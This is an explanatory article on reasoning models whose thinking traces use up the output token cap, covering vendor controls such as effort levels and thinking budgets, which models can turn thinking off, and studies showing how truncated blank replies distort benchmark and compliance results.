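# Reasoning models that cannot stop thinking: missing answers, compliance and fair comparison

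## How a reasoning model spends its output tokens

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It generates each token from the prompt and all the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. Examples are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The working is called the reasoning trace, and the text that follows it and reaches the user is called the visible answer.

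Users can turn thinking on or off in a hybrid reasoning model without changing its weights. An always-thinking model has no setting that turns thinking off, though it may still skip the reasoning trace on an easy request. In both kinds, the trace and the answer usually share one token allowance. If the trace uses all of it, the user pays for a reply that contains no answer. This is a nuisance for customers and a bigger problem for anyone measuring what the model can or will do.

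### The trace comes first

The boundary between trace and answer is easiest to see in models that people run on their own machines. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes one special marker to open its trace and another to close it. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, includes a parser that uses these markers to separate the reasoning from the rest of the output. The model has to generate the closing marker itself. Until it does, everything it writes is part of the trace, and no partial answer exists.

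Companies that sell access to their models show less of the reasoning. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes a response in which thinking blocks come before text blocks. A thinking block contains at most a summary of the raw trace, written by a different model, and on many models it is empty by default. Anthropic still charges for every token of the full trace, so the number of tokens billed does not match the visible text. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden tokens, depending on the problem.

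Describing the output as a trace followed by an answer slightly simplifies how newer models work. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 can write visible text before and between stretches of thinking, such as a short note on what they are about to do. Software can mistake such a note for the final answer, and OpenAI offers a label that tells the two apart. A reply that contains text may therefore still lack an answer. The useful measure is answer availability, the share of requests that return a complete visible answer.

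### Four controls and what each can guarantee

The output cap is the hard limit on all tokens in one reply, including both the trace and the answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* calls it a "hard cutoff" and adds that it does not change how the model allots its thinking. A cap of 1,000 therefore stops generation at 1,000 tokens but doesn't make the model plan a reply that fits. The cap limits spending on output but doesn't guarantee an answer. Whatever cap the customer chooses, the model also has its own maximum, which is 128,000 output tokens in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and a context window, which is the total amount of text, including the prompt, that it can handle at once.

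A thinking budget is a number of tokens for the trace alone, and its force depends on the system. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has a strict one: at the limit the model stops thinking and answers immediately. PaddlePaddle, an open-source framework from Baidu, documents how software can impose such a limit from outside:

1. The software scans the prompt to see whether a thinking segment is already open and how many tokens it contains.
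2. It counts each new token the model adds to that segment.
3. When the count reaches the budget, it overrides the model's own choice of next token and inserts a line break followed by the closing marker.

Budget forcing ends the reasoning trace at a chosen length and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. The model then has to continue from a trace that looks finished. With an output cap of 1,500 tokens and a strict reasoning budget of 500, nearly 1,000 tokens remain for the answer on any problem, though the model may not have made useful progress by token 500.

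Other thinking budgets are approximate. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the budget as a target and the output cap as the only hard limit. The budget must be at least 1,024 tokens and, except in one case involving tool calls, smaller than the output cap. Anthropic has since deprecated the setting, and its models from Claude 4.7 onward reject it. Google warns that Gemini models might exceed or fall short of their budgets, but Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, describes the budget as an upper limit. Either the two services enforce the parameter differently or one of the descriptions is imprecise. A tester can find out only by counting the thinking tokens returned.

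An effort level, such as low or high, guides how much the model thinks without fixing a token count. Anthropic calls it soft guidance and tells customers who need a firm limit to use the output cap. Google recommends lowering the level rather than the cap to get a cheaper reply that isn't cut off. That seems sensible for typical requests, but it doesn't protect against the occasional request that makes the model think for far too long. A developer's complaint on Google's forum, *thinkingLevel*, describes calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash at the "low" level that spent about 64,000 tokens on thinking and returned no output. The developer asked whether the search tool had bypassed the setting, so the level itself may not be at fault.

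Some models have an off switch that removes the reasoning trace altogether. This can be an effort value, such as "none", which Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists for GPT-5.1 and says earlier models do not support. With thinking off, the whole output cap is available for the answer. Some similar settings may not turn thinking off completely. Google's "minimal" level is equivalent to no thinking for most queries, but the model may still reason a little on complex ones. NVIDIA cautions in the documentation for its software for running models that the software's switch only changes the template around the prompt, so a model that ignores the template may still reason.

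### A worked example

The reply to a request includes a usage record that counts the tokens. An example published by OpenAI shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. That leaves 162 for the answer, so the customer never saw about 86% of the output.

Assuming the whole trace comes before the answer, the same generation under an output cap of 1,000 tokens would have stopped 24 tokens before the end of the trace. OpenAI would have charged for 75 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the customer would have seen nothing. A cap of 1,100 would have allowed 76 tokens of the answer, a little under half. Returning the full answer requires a cap of at least 1,186.

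A reply is truncated when it ends because it reached the output cap. Let T be the length of the trace, A the length of the answer and C the cap, all in tokens. The reply has no visible answer if C ≤ T, part of one if T < C < T + A, and a complete one if C ≥ T + A. The first condition doesn't depend on A, so even a one-word answer is lost if the trace reaches the cap. A cap of 200 tokens would be sound for an answer of about 160 tokens from a model without a trace, but a reasoning model whose trace uses all 200 returns no visible answer.

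Nobody knows T in advance, and it can change from one run to the next on the same prompt. OpenAI recommends that customers initially reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer, then adjust once they see how much reasoning their prompts need. That won't cover every case. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad posted a record of a Gemini 2.5 Pro run that used 65,535 thinking tokens, more than two and a half times OpenAI's figure, and returned no text. The reply from Google's side suggested a thinking budget of 1,024, or a newer model at a low thinking level.

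### What the customer's software receives

Programs use these models through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns a structured record. OpenAI's current interface marks a truncated reply as "incomplete" and gives the output cap as the reason. The older interface, Chat Completions, gives the finish reason "length". In both cases the network request succeeds, so a program that checks only for errors will carry on as usual.

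A program that reads only the text of a response may get an empty string. *Responses API* (2026), a report on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a record that contained reasoning items but no message item. The convenience text field that many programs read was therefore blank, although the usage count showed that the model had produced tokens. Another forum member replied that this was completely expected. The person who filed the report accepted the cause and asked for clearer documentation of the symptom. OpenAI's sample code handles this case by checking the status and the reason, then whether any text exists. If there is none, it prints a message that the tokens ran out during reasoning.

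### Other causes of an empty reply

An empty reply is one with no visible answer, whether or not truncation caused it. A full context window has the same effect as a low cap on output tokens, but Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate code for it.

A safety filter, a program that checks the prompt or the output for dangerous material, can also stop the text. Some records have separate fields for the filter's verdict on categories such as hate or violence. When Anthropic's safety classifiers intervene, its API gives the stop reason as "refusal" but otherwise returns the reply as a normal success. Anthropic charges for the output tokens up to that point. If the model itself declines by writing that it cannot help, the reply isn't empty, because those words are a visible answer.

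Technical faults can also cause missing answers. A rate limit or server failure produces an error code and is hard to miss, but other faults are harder to detect. *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0* describes a user whose model spent every output token on thinking when it read dense pages of data. The user tried to set a thinking budget to prevent this, but vLLM ignored the setting without a warning. The resulting record would show truncation but not the ignored setting. In the *Responses API* thread, a participant also claimed that Chat Completions can fail to return answer text the model had already begun when it reached the cap. The participant posted no record to support this, but if it is true, the model had started an answer in some of the responses that came back blank.

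Finally, a model can end its turn without writing any content. Anthropic describes replies of two or three tokens that are empty and have an ordinary "end of turn" code, typically after the model receives a tool result. Raising the output cap would not fix these replies.

A good record is usually enough to identify why a response is empty. In *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, Lifan posted one from OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort. The finish reason was "length", reasoning had used all 3,072 tokens allowed by the cap, the refusal field was empty and no safety filter had triggered, so the cause was truncation. Lifan had already raised the cap from 2,048 after the same failure, and found that resending the request sometimes worked.

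### Compliance, and three disputes

A scoring program that reads only the text cannot tell these cases apart, and its mistake depends on the test. It counts a blank response to a mathematics problem as a wrong answer, but may count a blank response to a harmful request as a refusal because it contains no harmful help.

The second error matters because researchers use "compliance" to mean two different things. Harmful compliance means helping with a harmful request. Instruction following means meeting the stated constraints of a harmless request, such as length or format. Developers want harmful compliance to be rare and instruction following to be common. Unrecognised truncation can lower both scores, making a model look safer and worse at following instructions than it is.

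Testers disagree on three questions. The first is whether to blame a missing answer on the tester for setting the cap too low, or on the model for failing to finish within a limit its users may also face. The second is how thinking affects compliance, in either sense of the word. The third is what counts as a fair comparison. With a hybrid model, a tester can run a same-weights comparison by turning thinking on and off, though other things may change between the two runs. An always-thinking model has to be compared with a different model, whose training will also differ.

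## Which models cannot be told not to think

A same-weights comparison requires a model that can run without thinking. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped offering the option to turn off thinking in their most capable models, though they kept it in some smaller and older ones.

### How the off switch came and went

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 with no way to turn reasoning off. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, read the documentation on launch day and found no support for system prompts, streaming or tools. OpenAI had raised the maximum output from 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o to 32,768 for o1-preview and 65,536 for o1-mini. For applications that needed consistently fast responses, it recommended GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, so turning thinking off meant changing models.

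Many 2025 models let customers turn thinking off. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped thinking if the customer set its thinking budget to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same parameter and did not accept zero. Customers found this confusing. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash problems while trying to deactivate thinking*, Belen_Cebrian complained of a 400 error, which means the server rejected the request as invalid. A reply pointed to a run in which zero had worked on Flash, and explained that Pro has no such option. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models did no thinking unless the customer asked for it.

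In November 2025, Google introduced thinking levels in place of budgets with Gemini 3. In *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) described the levels as "relative guidelines" and gave "low" and "high" as the options. Customers could no longer use the recommended control to request zero thinking.

Anthropic removed the option to turn off thinking from its Opus models in steps. Opus 4.8 thinks only on request. Opus 5 thinks by default, and customers can turn thinking off only at high effort or below. Opus 5.5 rejects the "disabled" setting at every effort level.

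OpenAI began removing the option to turn off thinking sooner. In August 2026, its *Using GPT-5.5* still listed "none" as an effort level. It advised keeping "none" for tasks where speed matters most, such as short voice replies and classification, and trying "low" first for work that involved tools, planning or search. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" level. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Sol accepts "none" but its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, does not, so a customer can lose the option in what looks like a minor upgrade.

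### The position in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI publish clear lists, but Google's position is harder to establish because the June 2026 version of its thinking guide stops at Gemini 3.5 Flash and the evidence on newer models is mostly second-hand. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports, based on the release notes for Google's app-building platform Firebase, that Gemini 4 Hydrogen rejects both a thinking budget and the "minimal" level, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash already rejected "minimal". Firebase doesn't offer every setting in Google's main API, so these limits might not apply there. But Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with faster AI execution* lists four levels for the model in general, and the lowest is "low". Google has probably removed even "minimal", its near-off setting, from Hydrogen.

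Less is known about the two other Gemini 4 models. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* lists four thinking levels for Neon, with "high" as the default. *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026), by ngrok, a company that routes requests to models, says customers can choose a thinking level for each request to Carbon. Neither source confirms that thinking can be turned off.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have instead moved toward letting users turn thinking off. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B were built to always think before answering. *Reasoning*, by Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, has a "reasoning only" category for models like these, but none of the seven models on its main list is in that category. Six are hybrids that think by default. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, has effort levels from "low" to "high" but no listed way to turn thinking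 off.

The table gives the lowest thinking setting for each group of models. Companies revise their documentation without notice, so each date is either a day when the source contained the information or the day the source was published.

| Models | Lowest setting available through the API | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos Preview; Opus 5.5 | No off switch; "disabled" returns an error | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 |
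| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | "between_tools", which turns off up-front thinking at high effort or below; "disabled" returns an error | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Off, at high effort or below | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and most older Claude models | Off | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | "low" | OpenAI, 25 November 2026 |
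| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | "none" | OpenAI, 25 November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | "low" | Firerun, 15 November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Four levels; off switch unconfirmed | Google, November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Thinking levels; off switch unconfirmed | ngrok, 11 November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | "low" | Google, 13 June 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash | "minimal", which does not guarantee zero thinking | Google, 13 June 2026 |
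| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A budget of 128 tokens | Google, 13 June 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off, with a budget of 0 | Google, 13 June 2026 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open-weight) | "low" | Together AI, 23 October 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.5 9B (hosted by Together AI) | Off | Together AI, 23 October 2026 |

Fable is a more expensive line than Opus, and Mythos is its counterpart for organisations that Anthropic has verified. A tester can't use any of these models, or GPT-6 Astra, to study the effect of thinking with the weights held fixed, and results from smaller or older models may not carry over.

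Sonnet 5.5 falls between the two kinds of model. Anthropic's API rejects "disabled" for it but accepts "between_tools". With that setting, it still writes short progress notes between calls to tools (outside programs such as a search engine). If a request involves no tools, the response contains only text, so a tester can run an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark on Sonnet 5.5 with and without thinking.

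Whether thinking can be turned off can also depend on the product. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* (as of 2 December 2026) says that Claude app users cannot turn thinking off for Opus 5 or Haiku 5.5. Developers can turn it off through the API. A test of Opus 5 with thinking off therefore measures a configuration that is unavailable in the app.

### Models that can skip the trace

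A model whose thinking cannot be turned off may still answer some requests without a reasoning trace. Anthropic calls its version of this adaptive thinking. Its *Steering thinking* explains that the model either thinks first or answers directly, depending on how complex each request appears. A simple factual question may get no trace, while a difficult debugging problem leads to deeper reasoning.

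The effort level changes how readily the model thinks, but no level guarantees a trace. Even at the two highest levels, the model may skip thinking when it only has to process the result of a tool call. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer. A benchmark of single questions could therefore overstate how much the model thinks late in a long conversation.

On 6 September 2026, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* said that Claude "always thinks" at the two highest effort levels. Anthropic had removed that claim by 31 October. It's unclear whether the models' behaviour had changed or the earlier description was wrong. Either way, a tester should not assume that every reply at a high effort setting will contain a trace.

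Treating the replies without a trace as a "thinking off" group would give misleading results, because the model tends to skip thinking on easy requests. The group would probably score well even if thinking made no difference to accuracy.

A tester needs to look at the token counts to find out which replies had a trace. For Claude models, Anthropic reports the number of thinking tokens. If the model skipped the trace, the response has no thinking block. An empty thinking block doesn't show that the model skipped it, because Anthropic often hides the text.

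### When the setting and the behaviour differ

Some developers try to prevent thinking by asking for a direct answer in the prompt. Anthropic suggested adding the line "Answer directly without deliberating" to individual messages, but warned that it doesn't reliably reduce thinking on Haiku 5.5.

The line also doesn't work on Fable 5.2 at most effort levels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Fable 5.1 usually follows such an instruction. In Anthropic's tests, the instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort, so the line fails at the default setting. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it tried or how often the model thought anyway, so the size of the change is unknown.

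The change can cause new empty replies. Suppose a developer relied on the line to fit answers from Fable 5.1 under a small output cap. With the same prompt and cap, Fable 5.2 can run out of tokens before it answers. On a benchmark, this would look like a drop in ability between versions. Anthropic advises removing the line and either lowering the effort level or raising the cap.

Users have also reported problems with formal settings, which should be more dependable than a sentence in a prompt. *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used* describes two calls to GPT-5.4 through Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface. Both set the effort level to "none" and asked the model to explain the theory of relativity. Without an output cap, the model returned normal text and the record showed no reasoning tokens. With a cap of 100 tokens, the answer was empty and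 the record showed 100 reasoning tokens.

A second user confirmed the problem and also found that, with "none" and a cap of 100, the newer Responses API returned text and no reasoning tokens. A later reply in the thread said the engineering team was looking into it.

Another participant offered a different explanation, a version of the claim about lost partial answers from the *Responses API* thread. The participant said that Chat Completions withheld GPT-5.4's unfinished answer and counted it as reasoning. They described an answer of about 500 tokens that would not appear under a cap of 300, 400 or 500, but would arrive whole under a high enough cap. Again, the participant provided no record to support the claim.

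I would not treat the GPT-5.4 report as proof that the model ignored "none".

The capped call would probably have ended early anyway, since explaining relativity normally takes more than 100 tokens. A call with "none" and a cap of several thousand tokens would help separate the two explanations, but nobody in the thread posted one. If the cap cancels the setting, reasoning tokens should appear, whereas if Chat Completions mislabels unfinished answers, the full text should arrive without any. Mislabelling would be a problem for testers, because the reasoning count is their main way to check whether a model thought.

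Hosting companies can also replace one setting with another. Together AI's version of DeepSeek V4 Pro supports only two effort levels, "high" and "max". It converts a request for "low" into "high" and a request for "high" into "max". A tester who thinks they are comparing "low" with "high" is therefore comparing "high" with "max".

Anthropic's API sometimes drops a setting without returning an error. If a developer turns thinking on between a tool call and its result, the API runs that request without thinking. Anthropic recommends checking for thinking blocks, but with adaptive thinking a missing block could also mean the model skipped thinking. Anthropic's notes on an optional header that some models ignore also warn that a setting can be accepted and have no effect.

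Users of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, have had similar doubts. In *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, letanloc complained of waiting more than 60 seconds for an answer to a simple question. A reply said removing a marker from the system prompt turns thinking off. Another suggestion was to set "include_thoughts" to false. In Google's Gemini API, that setting controls whether the customer sees a summary of the thinking, so it may only hide the trace.

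### Prefilled answers and forced tool calls

If a model has no setting to turn off thinking, a tester might try prefilling, which means writing the first words of the reply and having the model continue from them. If the reply already begins with "The answer is", the model has no place to think before answering.

Anthropic has blocked prefilled replies on its recent models. Claude 4.6 and later models, and Mythos Preview, reject them whether thinking is on or off. Earlier models reject them only when thinking is on. The newer rule therefore also covers hybrid models, and protecting the thinking stage can't be Anthropic's only reason for it.

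Another way is to require the model to call a particular tool. Where Anthropic allows this with adaptive thinking, the response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. Thinking cannot be turned off in Fable 5, but the model accepts forced tool calls, so a tester can get at least that first step without a thinking block. Fable 5.1 and 5.2, their Mythos counterparts, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject forced tool calls. Anthropic tells developers to let these models choose when to call a tool, and to use its structured output features if they need a fixed format.

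OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools through Chat Completions only with reasoning effort set to "none", while the Responses API supports tools with reasoning. Testers comparing the two modes on a task with tools therefore need the Responses API for both, so that the interface stays the same. At any effort level above "none", OpenAI also tells customers to remove the temperature setting, which controls randomness, and requests for token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" level, so testers cannot use either with that model.

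### Why the makers removed it

Anthropic and OpenAI say which models don't let customers turn reasoning off, but their documentation gives no reason for removing the option. When OpenAI released o1, it said it hid the reasoning trace so that it could monitor the model's reasoning without training that reasoning to look acceptable, and to protect its competitive advantage. Neither reason explains why customers can't turn reasoning off.

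Google has said more about its controls. Basu Mallick and Schmid presented thinking levels as a simpler parameter, and Google said when it announced Neon that it refines the levels to give customers finer control. This may explain why Google moved away from token budgets, but a set of levels could still include "off".

Poor performance without thinking may lead a company to remove the off switch from models that customers use mainly for long tasks with tools. Anthropic warns that Opus 5, with thinking off, occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text or includes internal tags in its answer. Haiku 5.5, also with thinking off, can skip a tool call it needs if the developer has asked for output in JSON, a structured data format. Anthropic doesn't cite these faults as a reason to remove the switch, though, and it has kept the switch on both models.

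## The view that a missing answer is the test's fault

Some testers argue that a blank reply should not count as a failure or a refusal if the model's reasoning used up the output cap. They attribute the blank to the cap and say it doesn't show whether the answer would have been correct or safe.

The makers' advice lends the view some support. OpenAI suggests reserving 25,000 tokens to start with, more than sixteen times the roughly 1,500 that some testers allow. A limit of 1,500 suits a different kind of model, and the obvious remedy is to raise it and rerun the test. If the view is right, most of the blank responses should then become answers.

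### Raising the cap

O'Hare (2026) ran into the problem in *The Copy Ceiling* while testing whether a model answers better when software adds text from a curated collection to the prompt. O'Hare put 117 questions to Qwen3.8-27B twice, once with the added text and once without, and capped each reply at 1,536 tokens. O'Hare describes this cap as the level below which the model's replies come back empty, but it was still too low for 42 of the 234 replies (18%), in which the model used all its tokens on the trace and gave no answer.

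The 42 blanks were spread over 28 questions. O'Hare reran both versions of these questions at 4,096 tokens and got both answers for 25 of them. The other three still lacked one answer each, so O'Hare dropped them.

O'Hare also ran a control experiment on 57 of the questions, sometimes shuffling the added text, removing key names from it or replacing it with unrelated text. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the model returned nothing for 35.7% to 50.0% of the questions, depending on the version of the text. O'Hare later repeated the experiment with a limit of 4,096 tokens and retried any blank once at 8,192. The share of questions without an answer fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%.

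The blanks had also damaged the comparisons. In the first run, the model answered only 23 questions with both the right text and the unrelated text. On those 23, answers given with the right text scored 0.39 points higher on a scale of 0 to 5. In the second run, the gap was 0.15. Both estimates are uncertain enough for chance to explain the difference. But the 23 questions were those on which the model had finished thinking early under both conditions, and they may well have been easier than the rest.

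O'Hare's reruns are good evidence for this view. Raising the cap less than threefold recovered most of the missing answers from the same model on the same questions. However, the reruns cover only one fairly small model, and a few answers were still missing after the retry at 8,192 tokens.

### Turning thinking off instead

Another remedy is to remove the reasoning trace. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who deserved credit for disputed inventions such as the radio and the telephone. They sent each model 1,380 prompts in twelve languages, repeated each prompt five times, and capped most responses at 1,500 tokens. Two reasoning models often ran out of tokens before finishing. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time, and MiniMax M2.7 about 80%.

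Guey and colleagues turned thinking off for both models and generated the replies again. Complete answers rose to about 95% for GLM-5.1 and 99% for MiniMax M2.7. They had also doubled MiniMax's cap to 3,000, so either change could have contributed to its gain. GLM-5.1's cap stayed the same, so its reasoning trace probably caused most of its missing answers.

Turning thinking off changes what the test measures. The published results for GLM-5.1 are for the model with thinking off, but customers get it with thinking on by default. Raising the cap instead would have tested the model as customers get it, but would have cost more.

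Testers cannot turn off thinking in models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but they can raise the cap or lower the effort level. In a separate test of ten models, O'Hare set the effort level to "low" wherever thinking could not be turned off, so that thinking would not cut off the answers.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument about output limits began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. They did well on small stacks, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers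 took this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

Critics replied that the longest solutions could not fit in the output. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which would take about 328,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move. The Apple researchers had allowed 64,000. Alex Lawsen made this argument in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named the model Claude Opus as a co-author. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed them with any token limit. He later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained errors, but his objections about the token limit and the unsolvable puzzles were sound.

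The output limit can't explain all the failures. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi collapsed by about ten disks, where the 1,023-move solution needs only about 10,000 tokens at the same rate. The Apple researchers also found that near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter traces as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. A model might stop early because the full answer would be very long, but that isn't truncation, and a higher cap wouldn't obviously fix it.

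Later tests partly supported this view. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles and let the models work through them in smaller steps. The models still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, where the solution has only 255 moves, but they solved solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers.

So the critics were right that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles tested the output limit, but the models also failed before reaching that limit, as the Apple researchers said. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may get further.

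### When more room does not help

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tried the remedy on a task that is surprisingly hard for models. They asked each model to count a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas. They lengthened the row until the model no longer gave the exact number more than half the time, and they call that length the model's counting capacity. They tested 205 models, some both with and without thinking, and the median capacity was 50 items.

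The researchers' scoring partly accepts the view that a missing answer is the test's fault. If a model gave ten replies in a row without a readable number, they stopped testing and recorded its capacity as a lower bound set by the output budget. DeepSeek V3.2 lost count at 12 items with thinking off. With thinking on, it reached at least 70 before it ran out of tokens, so they couldn't tell from that run how much further it might have counted.

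Dai and Fan retested the sixteen thinking configurations that had reached the 8,192-token limit, this time allowing 32,768 tokens. The higher limit raised their capacity by a median of only about a dozen items, and ten of the sixteen retests still gave only a lower bound on capacity.

The token counts help explain why the gain was so small. On rows they could count, six representative configurations used between 9 and 230 tokens per item. They listed the items several times, in groups, and checked the subtotals. On rows just past their counting limit, their token use jumped. The median rose from 1,400 tokens to 21,000 in one configuration, and from 16,000 to the cap of 32,768 in another. With four times the cap, the models still ran out of tokens at nearly the same row lengths.

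This is the best evidence against always blaming the tester. The models ran out of tokens at about the point where they could no longer do the task, so in these cases a missing answer did reflect ability. But counting identical items is unusual because a model can't usefully write down a partial count when nothing in the row marks where it stopped. On tasks whose running value the model could write down, such as following a chain of pointers, three models handled loads up to several times their counting capacity. A higher cap may therefore help more on ordinary mathematics or coding than it did here.

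A low cap could also have hidden a benefit of thinking, and Dai and Fan checked this by comparing the same weights with thinking on and off. They started with 90 models and used token counts to see whether the setting had worked. They excluded eight because the provider had ignored the request to turn thinking off, and five more because they found no reasoning in either condition. In the remaining 77 pairs, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with thinking on. Raising the cap for the models that had run out of tokens moved the median change from zero to one item.

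The sorting isn't perfect. One of the five models classed as having no reasoning, a version of Qwen3.5 Flash, averaged 2 tokens per reply with thinking off and 2,015 with it on, so it appears to have reasoning that can be turned on and off.

GLM-5.1 is among the eight models whose provider ignored the request, yet Guey and colleagues succeeded in turning its thinking off. The two results may be compatible. In Dai and Fan's test, GLM-5.1 averaged 32 tokens per reply with thinking "off" and 447 with it on, so the setting may have shortened the trace without removing it. That could have been enough for most replies to reach an answer. The two teams may also have used different hosts.

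Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is a harder case for this view because the tester had already given it a very high cap. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026), six models played a guessing game against themselves. In one role, the model saw up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs and asked yes-or-no questions to identify a secret one. In the other, it saw only the secret paragraph and answered the questions. With 1,024 paragraphs, the model got ten questions, enough to find the target only if each question halved the number of remaining paragraphs.

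At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent between 30,000 and 61,000 tokens thinking on a single call, and it kept reaching its 64,000-token output limit before it had finished its answer. (A call that used only 30,000 would have had room to spare, so that range presumably includes some that finished.)

Potash's software did not detect the truncation because it checked for the stop reason "max_tokens", which is Anthropic's spelling, while Google's API returns "MAX_TOKENS". The software therefore picked sentences out of the unfinished replies and submitted them as moves. One sentence submitted as a question was "How many of those are there?" The fault affected 96 calls in 33 of the 68 games. Gemini lost all eight games with 1,024 paragraphs.

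When Potash reran the games at medium effort, Gemini won six of those eight. It finished second of the six models overall, with 55 wins out of 68.

The original score of zero was plainly the test's fault, as this view predicts, but the fix was to have the model think less. According to Potash, raising the cap doesn't help because the model's thinking expands to fill it. The paper's token counts don't prove this, since they come from calls under the existing limit. This may not matter much in practice, because Potash describes the 64,000 tokens as the model's own output budget, so there was probably little room to raise the cap. Gemini's six wins also came at medium effort, and its score at high effort is still unknown.

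### Losses concentrated in a few models

A token cap that suits most models can be far too low for one of them. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion to seek outside help, and then changed the subject. The researchers left thinking at each model's default and capped every reply at 5,000 tokens.

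Only 407 of the 41,450 replies, or 1.0%, contained no text. Seven chatbots produced all of them.

| Chatbot | Empty replies that reached the cap | Empty replies below the cap | Median trace, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 351 | 7 | 187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 31 | 488 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 0 | 307 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 3 | 1,187 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 2 | 408 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1 | 0 | 380 |
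| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 1 | 191 |
| Total | 363 | 44 | |

GLM 5.3 lost between 11% and 18% of its replies to the cap, compared with an overall rate of 1.0%. The range is wide because the script called for between 13 and 22 replies in nearly every conversation, which comes to roughly 1,950 to 3,300 replies across GLM 5.3's 150 conversations.

A tester could not have predicted the missing answers from the length of a typical reply. GLM 5.3's median trace was 187 tokens long, so a cap of 5,000 looks generous. Kimi K3's median trace was about six times as long, yet it reached the cap without answering only four times. The number of missing answers depends on how often a model produces an extremely long trace, which the median does not show. A pilot run would have to be large enough to catch these cases.

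It's unclear whether GLM 5.3 would have answered with a higher cap. If its long traces would have ended at 6,000 or 8,000 tokens, the cap caused the missing answers. But some small models get stuck and never end their traces, and if GLM 5.3 was doing the same, a higher cap would only have raised the bill. Rerunning the 351 replies at a much higher cap would help settle this. A higher cap would not help with the 44 blanks that never reached the cap, 31 of which came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

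Nepal and colleagues excluded empty replies when they analysed what the chatbots said. Their main measure was how many times the user refused outside help before the chatbot stopped recommending it. Another model judged each reply during the conversation, and the count ended at the first reply without a recommendation. If the judge scored an empty reply as having no recommendation, an overlong trace would have made it look as if GLM 5.3 had stopped recommending help.

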